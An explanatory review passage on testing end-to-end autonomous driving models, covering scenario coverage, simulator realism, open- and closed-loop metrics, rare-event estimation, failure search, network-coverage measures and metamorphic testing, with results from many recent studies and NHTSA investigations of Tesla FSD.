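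### Failures named afterwards and failures predicted beforehand

Adding a failure to the catalogue deals with that failure, but whether it supports a safety claim depends on how many others remain. That is why it matters whether the engineers could have predicted the failure before seeing it.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of the difference. Its software combines existing driving models with separate perception tools and hand-designed driving skills, such as passing an obstacle, without retraining the models. The researchers developed it on other CARLA benchmarks, froze it, and ran it on Fail2Drive before revising it using records of those runs. The table gives average success over the standard and changed routes.

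| System | SimLingo | AutoMoT |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 67.2% | 64.0% |
| With ROSE-Drive, before revision | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| With ROSE-Drive, after revision | 92.0% | 89.0% |

About half of SimLingo's 24.8-point improvement came before anybody had used the benchmark's failures to change the software, and that half is evidence of general ability. The rest came after those failures had informed changes, so the final 92% is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a class of surprise outside the benchmark's seventeen. The same caution applies to *AutoAgent0* (2026), which checks a model's planned path against a separate description of the scene before the car follows it. It improved all three models tested on Fail2Drive, with larger gains in driving score on the changed routes, but its developers had added specially trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles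 for that benchmark.

General improvements are possible without such help. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, gave SimLingo extra training on standard CARLA routes, using examples of how to avoid or recover from its own mistakes. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55% to 66%. Some of the original failures must therefore have come from generally weak driving. This supports the defenders, because it means a developer may fix failures that nobody has listed.

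Some of the remaining failures are easier to predict than others. An engineer working through the six layers of a scene could have listed a blocked road, an animal or a snow-covered stop sign without knowing which system was under test. The same engineer would have found it much harder to predict that one network needs the cones and another the sign, or that TFv6 might drive past a trampoline but stop for a plastic chair. These responses depend on the training data and on what each network happened to learn from it.

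Ling and colleagues found a similar result with SimLingo, which can write a short description of the scene before planning. The description helped on 14.5% of Bench2Drive's routes and made driving worse on 23.6%. Using scenario features such as weather and traffic density to decide when to write it gave a success rate of 71.4%, hardly better than the 71.0% from writing it at random about half the time. A small classifier that used the network's internal state reached 76.2%, but one trained on another model's internal state reached only 71.6% with SimLingo. The scenario features thus contained little information about when the description would help, and the useful signal was partly specific to the network.

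If engineers had a list of the details that affect a network's output, testing them would be easy. Twenty yes-or-no details have about a million combinations, but pairwise coverage, which tests every combination of values for any two details, needs only a handful of runs for each traffic situation. Finding out which details belong on the list is harder, and the list may change when developers retrain the model to fix a failure.

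An experiment by Bulat and colleagues with a simulated warehouse robot shows how serious this problem can be. The original navigation network drove too cautiously around stacks of cartons. It passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 runs where there was room, and stopped in all 15 runs where there wasn't. After further training on demonstrations with other kinds of obstacle, it passed in all 35 runs where there was room, but drove into the stacks in the other 15. A developer who retested only the runs that had originally failed would have seen them all succeed and missed the new collisions.

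### Evidence from vehicles on the road

All of these experiments used research models in simulation. The CARLA models learned from a small set of digital objects, often by imitating a rule-based driver, whereas companies can train on varied recordings from real fleets and add other safeguards. The 22.8% fall is therefore not an estimate for a robotaxi. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and call robustness in CARLA necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on the road. Whether it is necessary is debatable for a system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics are unrealistic. The experiments do show that a network can pass the standard version of a scenario and fail a version that any driver would consider equivalent.

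Public evidence from real vehicles is more limited. The largest relevant cases concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the company has described as end-to-end since 2024. FSD in customers' cars requires human supervision, so it isn't an ADS in the sense used here. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relays a report in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that NHTSA is examining about 3.2 million Teslas that have used FSD. The investigation includes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. It had reached the last stage before the agency either closes the case or seeks a recall.

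A catalogue that describes only vehicle motion leaves glare and fog in *n*, so the crashes illustrate why such a catalogue isn't enough. But they also support the defenders' case, because these conditions could be predicted from the physics of a camera, without any knowledge of the network. JAMA's camera grid already includes low sun, and according to the same report, Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

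In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into more ordinary situations after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (新华社, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light. Any urban scenario catalogue would include red lights, so a missing category probably doesn't explain these crashes. The lights or junctions may have had some unusual feature, but the fault could equally lie in planning, the map or the driver's supervision. It is similarly unclear why Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction closures.

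Neither investigation has published the sensor data or the developer's earlier test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed in an untested kind of scene or in one they had appeared to handle reliably. Companies with large fleets could find out by selecting thousands of real cut-ins with nearly the same speeds and gaps, grouping them by light, weather and type of vehicle, and comparing how often the system braked late. If the rates were similar in every group, the traffic parameters would capture most of what the system responds to. A large difference would show the developer which of the labelled details to add to the catalogue.

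## Can a simulator show an end-to-end model what the scenario describes?

Engineers can test the planner in a modular stack by sending it a list of objects. Twenty road users with eight numbers each, such as position, speed and size, make 160 numbers per time step, and a simulator can calculate them all exactly from the scenario. An end-to-end model needs sensor data instead. Six 1920 × 1080 cameras produce about 37 million numbers per time step, and in a closed-loop test nearly all of them change whenever the car moves. The test result may depend on how the simulator fills in details the scenario doesn't specify.

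Engineers can try to avoid simulating images altogether. *FlowSim* (2026) presents a simulator that predicts the network's internal representation of the next scene and passes it to the unchanged planning part. This saves a lot of computation, and the planner behaved about as consistently as it did with simulated images. But the part of the network that interprets images never runs on the new scenes, so this kind of test can't reveal that this part would miss a white trailer.

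### Four sources of sensor data

| Source | What engineers can vary | What it distorts | How far the car can leave a recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Anything with a digital model | Appearance, vehicle physics | No limit, as there is no recording |
| Replayed log | Nothing | The link between the car's actions and what it senses next | Not at all |
| Neural reconstruction | The car's path, other road users | Views that no camera recorded, inserted objects | Roughly 1 to 4 metres |
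| Generative world model | Anything a prompt or layout can describe | Objects may change, vanish or appear | No fixed limit, but errors are hard to detect |

CARLA, which Fail2Drive uses, is built on a game engine. A neural reconstruction starts from a real drive. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, software represents the scene as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. The software adjusts the blobs until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. It can then render the scene from new positions.

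Carmakers already reconstruct driving scenes for simulation on a large scale. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with Li Auto, reports that NVIDIA's system reconstructs 4,000 scenes and evaluates four million clips a day. The software keeps vehicles, pedestrians, road and background in separate layers, so engineers can delete a car or make one cut in earlier.

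Ordinary splatting gives each blob a fixed colour, so a traffic light may get stuck in one state or blur between two. Both companies therefore let the colours of lights vary with time. Inserted vehicles often have the wrong colours and no shadow, which NVIDIA corrects with a generative model called Harmonizer. The corrected images look better, but they usually score worse on image quality and on the tasks that driving software performs with them. A person's impression of realism is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is suitable for testing a network. According to NVIDIA, engineers can fix the lower scores by retraining Harmonizer on about 3,000 or more image pairs from the cameras they use.

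A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next images from the previous ones, the car's actions and a description such as "rainy dusk". It can depict situations that nobody has recorded, but engineers then have no real images to compare its output with.

### How far can the car leave the recorded path?

A lane change moves the cameras about 3.5 metres sideways. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on reconstructions using datasets in which cars had driven along the same street in different lanes. They reconstructed each scene from one lane and compared the view rendered from another lane with real images taken there. Across nine methods, a standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by 24.6% on average, from 20.7 to 15.6 decibels, which means the squared error roughly tripled. When the test route crossed a junction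 in a different direction, the measure fell by 27–35%.

Generative models helped in only some cases. One method that used them lost 25.3% in lane changes, slightly more than plain Gaussian splatting (23.4%). When the camera turned without moving sideways, the method lost only 4.9%, compared with 24.2% for plain Gaussian splatting.

Newer methods tolerate larger shifts, but there is no agreed safe distance. In *DriveSplat* (2025), an earlier method produced visible errors in road markings after a shift of 1 metre. The paper's new method did better at 1 and 2 metres, but at 5 metres no method was clearly best. In *Drive2Gauss* (2026), which tested shifts of 1, 2 and 4 metres, every method got worse as the shift grew.

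Some benchmarks therefore limit how far the car may stray from the recorded route. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a public challenge using NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, in which scoring stops when the car leaves a 4-metre corridor around that route. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), so they don't react if the car brakes early. The images become less accurate as the ADS departs from what the recorded driver did, and are least accurate when it swerves in an emergency.

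World models can produce better-looking images than splatting methods after a large camera shift. On five test scenes, *GeoDrive* (2025) scored better than a splatting method when the camera moved sideways. But the scores compare the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a realistic street scene could score well even if a cyclist had vanished from it.

Rendering errors can change a model's plan even on the recorded path. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gives results for the end-to-end model UniAD with real images and with images from four simulators:

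| Images | Average distance between planned and recorded path | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The best results came from the simulator that the paper introduces. With a threshold of three seconds, the results from the other three simulators would count as critical, but the result with real images would not.

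### The same tests in simulation and reality

The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared an end-to-end model that used a camera with a modular system that used lidar. They also ran two hybrid tests. In one, the real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they added virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

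| Test | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end model, the simulator produced failures that didn't happen in reality and missed those that did. Its physics was also inaccurate. For example, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one at the same throttle settings. But when the real car received simulated images, the end-to-end model still failed every run with difficult obstacles, so the images were the main cause. The modular system's problem was also perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions,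 it had no failures in simulation or reality.

The experiment is small, and its simulator used a game engine. The end-to-end model was trained only on real images from 50 laps in one room, so the simulated images were unfamiliar to it. Reconstructed images may reduce this problem. *Cam2Sim* (2026) recreated a real city drive in CARLA and reports that an end-to-end model's behaviour was closer to reality with Gaussian-splatted images than with CARLA's own.

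Controlled comparisons with full-size cars are much harder. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that nobody can reproduce the traffic at a real junction exactly, and that staging it could endanger other road users. Li Auto instead reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, runs its software in them, and checks whether the car behaves as it did on the road. It calculates the agreement for groups of similar events, such as cut-ins at more than 80 km/h, which shows engineers where the simulator is weak. But if the simulated car follows the real one closely, the check covers only views near the recorded path, where reconstruction works best.

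Li Auto also reduces the distance the simulator has to cover. In some tests, the car follows its recorded path, with the original images, until a chosen moment when the software takes control. This method suits tests of a sudden cut-in, but not tests of whether the ADS would have slowed down earlier and avoided the conflict.

Matched tests can also show how closely simulated and real results correlate. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses these paired results to estimate real-world performance more precisely. NVIDIA says on a product page that AlpaSim can reduce the variance of key real-world metrics by up to 83%. With the usual statistical method, the reduction is at most the square of the correlation, so even this best case would require a strong correlation of at least 0.91.

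### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Open-loop tests can use real images throughout, so they would be an attractive substitute for closed-loop simulation if they led to the same conclusions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop benchmark results with driving scores on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

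The older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, barely predicted the models' scores. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1, because a smaller distance should go with a higher score. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven models, though the values they list give about −0.14. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

The overall NAVSIM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Among its components, progress along the route alone had a correlation of 0.83, but collision avoidance had only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight, yet came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is uncertain because the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately.

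*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced NAVSIMv2, also found a strong relationship in a larger comparison. Across 83 planners, it reports an R² of 0.8 between pseudo-simulation and closed-loop results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.89. But this shows only that the test ranks planners well. Two tests can rank planners identically even if a particular planner fails different cut-ins in each.

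The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results also weakens in longer tests. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran models trained on NAVSIM in closed loop for 4 to 16 seconds, and the correlation dropped sharply once a run lasted longer than the period the model plans for at one time.

Zhao and colleagues found that unfamiliar images made the models plan badly, but converting the network's internal representation of those images into one that resembled its training data largely corrected this. The larger problem was the training objective. The models learned to match a complete recorded path, whereas a car in traffic follows only the start of each plan before making another, and other drivers react to what it does. Correcting both problems raised one model's closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 45.3 to 62.7. More realistic images alone would therefore not make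 open-loop test results reliable. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing a model both on real logs and in a closed loop with reactive traffic.

### Did the requested scenario happen?

A generative simulator may not produce the scenario that engineers request. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night might result in a daytime scene with only cars. If the ADS drives through that scene safely, a developer who counts prompts would wrongly mark the rainy crossing as covered.

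Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose keeping three separate counts:

- **Requested:** the conditions and interactions the tester asked for.
- **Realised:** those that actually occurred in the run.
- **Valid:** those supported by a plausible run that is neither a duplicate nor the result of a simulator error.

Valid coverage is the share of requested items that have valid evidence. If a developer requests 100 combinations, 84 occur, and simulator errors invalidate 24 of those, coverage is 60%. Because generated traffic can react to the ego vehicle, the developer has to measure coverage again for each new driving system.

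The researchers tried the method on DriveArena, which combines simulated traffic with a world model that generates the camera images. They requested 360 runs with two end-to-end models, using six prompts, including one that described fog at dawn with cyclists.

| Model | 5-second runs fully realised | 7.5-second runs fully realised |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

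Of the 360 runs, 304 (84%) were fully realised and the other 56 only partly. In one group of 15 longer runs, UniAD produced no plans, so those runs provided no evidence about its driving. "Fully realised" meant only that the simulator had produced a complete record of the run. Cui and colleagues did not independently check whether the images showed the requested fog or rain, so the 84% may be too high.

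They also examined 1,219 collisions, hard stops and similar events from TeraSim, a traffic simulator, and classified 690 (57%) as artefacts. An emergency stop caused by a break in the digital map would be one example. When software chose 100 events only to maximise coverage, it selected 58 artefacts and 17 valid failures of the driving system. Using the WM-Cov rule instead gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost the same coverage (0.23 against 0.24).

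That comparison favours WM-Cov, since its rule penalises events already marked as likely artefacts. Labelling the events is the difficult part in practice. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disagreements about duplicates, although the artefact labels always matched. The 57% is not an error rate for world models, because TeraSim's events came from simulated traffic without generated images. The three counts are still useful because they prevent a developer from treating a prompt as a completed test.

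### Qualifying the simulator

Until October 2026, there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator was trustworthy enough for testing an ADS. That month, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying "virtual test environments" in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels as the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The last level matters because a simulator accurate enough for car-following on a dry motorway may be unsuitable for simulating pedestrians at night.

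The scheme does not cover the assessment of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the performance of the ADS. This division suits a game engine, where engineers can replace the camera model without changing the traffic model. In a world model, one network may produce the light, the road and the other vehicles together, so an assessor can't easily examine them separately.

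Every reconstructed scene is a new model with its own errors, and an assessor can't inspect 4,000 of them a day. The assessor would have to judge the process that produces the scenes and the automatic checks on them, or qualify the simulator only within a specified distance of the recorded path.

Physical tests can provide part of the evidence. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes a procedure for comparing simulated results with track tests at a Canadian government test centre. A track works well for staging a cut-in but not for reproducing all the visual variety of a city. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving models, contributed to the ISO scheme. Its policy lead, Daniel Quirke, told Highways News that the company looks forward to seeing the scheme "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation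 methods".

### Shared blind spots

A simulator trained on the same recordings as the driving model may be missing the same examples. Suppose the recordings contain almost no mirror-polished tankers. When engineers request one, the simulator might draw an ordinary tanker with a slight shine, because most tankers in the recordings look like that. The driving model handles this familiar vehicle well, and the developer records a pass even though the model was never tested on a mirror-polished tanker.

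This argument is weaker for reconstructions. The software fits each one to a particular drive, so even a rare tanker that a fleet car filmed only once can appear roughly as it did on the road. But learned components can introduce shared errors. Generative models fill in the parts of a vehicle that no camera recorded, probably making those parts look more typical than they were. The software also relies on labels, often produced automatically, to separate moving objects from the background. If the labelling network misses an odd vehicle, the reconstruction may blur it into the background. Li Auto filters out frames with poor labels, which improves the images but could remove unusual objects.

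Corrections for unfamiliar images carry a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues improved their models' planning by making the internal representations of new images resemble those of the training images. If an object is truly unfamiliar, the same correction could make it look ordinary to the planner and hide a failure that would happen on the road.

Training the simulator on different data from the driving model's would reduce the risk but not remove it. The game engine in the model-car experiment was not trained on the driving model's data, yet it did not reveal any of the three failures in the unfamiliar room. Lambertenghi and colleagues think its unchanging visuals hid the differences that made the model fail in reality.

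A developer could measure the problem by collecting real failures that neither the simulator nor the driving model had trained on, recreating them in the simulator and counting how many recur. If only 10 of 40 failures recurred, the simulator would have missed three-quarters of them. Recreating drives that went well would reveal failures that occur only in simulation. The developer would need separate results for reconstructions and for scenes generated from a prompt, because only a reconstruction starts with a recording of the object that caused the failure.

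## Can the coverage argument be repaired for end-to-end models?

Song and colleagues at University College London and Volvo Cars searched for research on the two questions practitioners had rated highest: how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. They found 17 relevant papers and asked 21 practitioners from one carmaker to assess them. Sixteen of the papers describe ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one addresses completeness.

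That paper starts from a list of driving skills, such as changing lanes. It finds recordings of each skill and learns how the scenario parameters vary together, so that engineers can generate plausible variations. The practitioners found it highly relevant, but four questions remained unresolved:

- How should developers set coverage targets?
- How much coverage can they realistically achieve?
- How can they measure it in a meaningful way?
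- How do such measures relate to complete testing and to safety?

Passed tests imply a low crash rate only if the scenario categories are exhaustive, the exposures are known, the tested points represent their neighbours, and the tests reproduce whatever matters on the road. Researchers have proposed several ways to make these premises more believable for an end-to-end model, but most help with one premise while making the argument depend more on another.

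### Adding appearance to the catalogue

If a model responds to paint and light, engineers can add them to the scenario. The practitioners had seen the need for this when some clothing colours blended into the background and the perception software missed part or all of the pedestrian. They were more doubtful about research that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record the resulting images.

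Adding these details strengthens the premise that the tests reproduce what matters, but it also makes the space much larger. Six more parameters for appearance and sensor conditions would raise the cut-in's 100 million combinations to 100 trillion, which would take about 3.2 million years to test at one run per second. Each test in any feasible set would therefore have to represent far more neighbouring combinations.

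Random sampling avoids this problem, because the rule of three holds for any number of parameters. But the runs have to match real traffic, so the richer catalogue needs much more detailed exposure data, such as how often a dark coat, a wet road and a low sun occur together.

Another option is to concentrate on the parameters that matter most. EpiTESTER, from one of the 16 papers on critical scenarios, temporarily fixes the less important parameters while it searches the others. The practitioners thought this would help with their growing scenario database. However, EpiTESTER can rank only the parameters engineers included, and the ranking may not carry over to another network. For example, in Fail2Drive, one model depended on the cones at the roadworks and another on the sign.

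### Searching for failures

Most of the 16 papers use software to search for scenarios in which the system fails. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program disturbs the simulation and is rewarded for causing a collision, with a larger reward if the disturbances are likely. Evolutionary methods keep the most dangerous scenarios from each round and recombine them.

Researchers from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics tried this on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026). They simulated a car cutting in and added errors to the position the planner received for it. At a distance of 50 metres, the errors along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. They compared random errors with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model,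 a generative network trained on increasingly dangerous errors.

| Source of the position errors | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% figure measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck crashes in cut-ins. Only the random runs can be used to estimate the failure rate, and that estimate is below 0.15% for this scenario and assumed level of error. Adaptive stress testing also relied on much less likely errors than the diffusion model did, and it tended to repeat the same pattern. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

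These results are useful because engineers can study failures that did not appear in 2,000 random runs. But the planner follows a hierarchy of rules and receives a list of objects, so the search had to vary only two numbers per time step. For an end-to-end model, the search would have to vary the images and keep them realistic.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on the same two driving models, with the same budget of 4,000 evaluations. The full method trains an adversarial car and then uses an evolutionary search to vary the starting positions and speeds. It found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. A developer who used only the trained adversary would have missed these additional failures without knowing it. The rule of three doesn't apply to such searches, because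 their runs aren't a random sample of traffic.

A search can always produce a crash by making another car cut in too close to avoid, so Humeniuk and colleagues counted a collision as valid only if the adversary had left a safe distance, a rule inspired by ISO 34502. They then grouped about 200 failures per model into roughly 12 patterns, few enough to investigate. Their simulator was two-dimensional, and the driving models received positions and speeds instead of images.

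Failure search tests the premise about neighbours by looking between the points that engineers have already tried. One counterexample disproves the premise for that region, but a search that finds nothing supports it only as far as the search is known to work. Developers could check how well a search works by training, for instance, 20 versions of a model, each with a known weakness, and counting how many weaknesses it exposes. Even a search that found 18 might miss a different kind of fault. Many searches are guided by criticality metrics, so they may miss a failure if the metrics don't worsen near it.

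### Estimating a rare failure rate

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it is slow when failures are rare. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed as roughly 1/(*pε*²), where *p* is the failure probability and *ε* the relative error. To estimate a probability of 1 in 50,000 to within about 10%, engineers need roughly 5 million runs.

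Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. For example:

1. In traffic, 1 in 1,000 cut-ins has a very short gap. The ADS crashes in 2% of those and in none of the others, so the true probability is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.
2. Engineers run 10,000 cut-ins and make the gap very short in half of them. They can expect about 100 crashes.
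3. Very short gaps are now 500 times as common as in traffic, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash.
4. The estimate is 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002.

This needs one five-hundredth as many runs for about the same precision. Real gains are usually smaller, because engineers don't know in advance where the failures are. O'Kelly and colleagues tested an end-to-end driving network on a simulated motorway, and their method was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling.

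Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger application from the University of Michigan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In their simulated traffic, each driver occasionally overlooks a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers tuned these lapses to real crash statistics, and the traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads. At critical moments, the software makes one vehicle more likely to do something dangerous and gives the result less weight to compensate.

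In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. They estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, based on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test facility. They also found a fault that nobody had listed, in which the ADS replanned its path and then got stuck if another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position. The Autoware developers fixed the fault.

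The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the true positions of all objects, so the estimate leaves out every failure that begins with the sensors. They suggest adding sensor simulation for end-to-end systems. Autoware also crashed often enough to make its crash rate easy to measure. Measuring a system as safe as a human driver would probably take many more laps.

#### What the estimate depends on

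Rare-event estimation is attractive for an end-to-end model because it doesn't require neighbouring scenarios to behave alike, but it depends heavily on exposure. If very short gaps occur in 3 of every 1,000 cut-ins instead of the assumed 1, the true crash rate in the example is three times the estimate. The simulation would still produce about 100 crashes, and its results would not reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability is meaningful only if engineers can estimate the underlying distribution of roads and drivers.

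Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the assumed human crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) gives an earlier estimate for Autoware.Universe of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The later study's ratio is half as large, and its different human crash rate accounts for more of that change than its new estimate for the software.

The sampling can also concentrate on the wrong danger. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the altered distribution must at least include every scenario in which a failure is possible. Meeting this condition may not be enough. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins involves a polished tanker and that the ADS fails in half of those, whatever the gap. These failures add 0.00005 to the crash probability, bringing the true total to 0.00007. But only 5,000 of the simulated cut-ins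 have ordinary gaps, so there is a 78% chance that none of them includes a tanker failure. In that case, engineers would usually report a crash probability of about 0.00002, with a small margin of error.

The method is unbiased because its errors average out. Most estimates would be too low, but an occasional draw would include a tanker failure with a large weight and push the estimate far too high. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the ADS to decide which manoeuvres are dangerous. This works well if the ADS fails where people do, but Liu and colleagues also warn that the failures of end-to-end models are unpredictable and can occur during routine driving.

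Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose 1 in 10 cut-ins brings the cars within 10 metres of each other, 1 in 10 of those within 5 metres, and so on through five stages, the last being a crash. The crash probability is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers can estimate each stage's probability from perhaps a thousand runs, starting each new stage by slightly varying the most dangerous runs of the previous one.

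The practitioners in the carmaker study already used similar techniques, but they saw the large number of scenario parameters as a serious limitation. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes another weakness, which its proposed method is meant to reduce. With several separate failure regions, the samples can become trapped near one and give a wrong estimate. An end-to-end model that ignores white trailers may have a separate failure region with few near misses leading towards it.

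The Michigan researchers' other test keeps the assumption about neighbours, that a system that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. It also assumes that fewer cases count as similar when the case is hard. On this basis, they generated just 36 cut-in cases, which differ only in gap and relative speed, for a confidence level of 95%. That confidence level depends on the assumptions as much as on the tests. To show that the method works on a track, they ran ten cases with a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which passed them all. Even if those ten had been a random sample, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 26%.

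### Covering the network's internal states

People choose the categories in a catalogue, so researchers have looked for a measure of coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test. This is similar to how software testers count the lines of code that have run at least once. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later variants. Surprise adequacy, a different approach explained in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), measures how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data.

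Counting active neurons one at a time shows very little, because the network's behavior depends on which neurons are active together. If a single image activated every neuron, coverage would be 100% after one test, but even a thousand neurons that are simply on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. More sophisticated measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading one in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* and found that adding a test can lower the score and that the order of the tests can change it.

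*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether unusual internal states go along with failures in driving. It used VAD, an end-to-end planner, and 5,119 recorded moments. A moment counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user that the human avoided. Failures made up 31% of the moments. The researchers then tried to predict the failures from different kinds of information and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

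| Information used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | Novelty compared with training data | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty compared with training data | 0.526 |
| Internal planning features | Trained on labelled failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, navigation command and planned path | Trained on labelled failures | 0.900 |
| All information from the previous two rows | Trained on labelled failures | 0.890 |

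The novelty of VAD's image features and bird's-eye-view features (its internal representation of the scene from above) was almost useless for predicting its failures. A monitor with no access to the network's internal state predicted them much better, and adding the internal planning features to that monitor didn't improve it.

The comparison favours the trained monitors somewhat, because they learned from examples of failure and the novelty scores didn't. A monitor that uses the planned path also has an advantage when the failure is defined by that path. When the monitor instead had to predict whether the path came within a metre of another road user, its AUROC fell to 0.703, about the same as for the planning features alone.

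Even so, the audit is discouraging for internal-state coverage. Spreading tests across unusual internal states would be a good way to find VAD's failures if they occurred mainly in those states, but the audit gives little reason to think they do. This evidence is indirect, though, because Advani and colleagues measured novelty, not coverage. They averaged the features over the whole image or scene, which could hide a small but important object, and they tested VAD only in open loop. Novelty was also more useful for LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, with an AUROC of up to 0.729.

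Internal-state coverage is meant to support the premise that the categories are exhaustive, by finding distinctions that people overlooked. Testers can now use it to find extra scenes to test, but nobody has shown that a high coverage score means few failures remain.

### Changing only what should not matter

Fail2Drive compared pairs of routes that differed in a specific way. Software testers use a similar idea, called metamorphic testing. Instead of specifying the correct output for each test, they write a rule about how the output should respond to a change. For a cut-in, the rules might be:

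| Change | Expected effect on the ADS |
|---|---|
| Repaint the other car | Almost none |
| Replace the buildings in the background | Almost none |
| Make the road wet | It brakes no later |
| Remove the other car | It no longer brakes |

The first two rules test the premise about neighbours directly. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 cut-ins at random, run each with two random paint colours, and find that the colour never changes the result. By the rule of three, colour changes the result in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such pairs. This gives the engineers a reason to leave paint out of the catalogue, which helps limit the number of dimensions. The rest of the scene has to vary from pair to pair, because colour might matter only in some conditions, such as a low sun.

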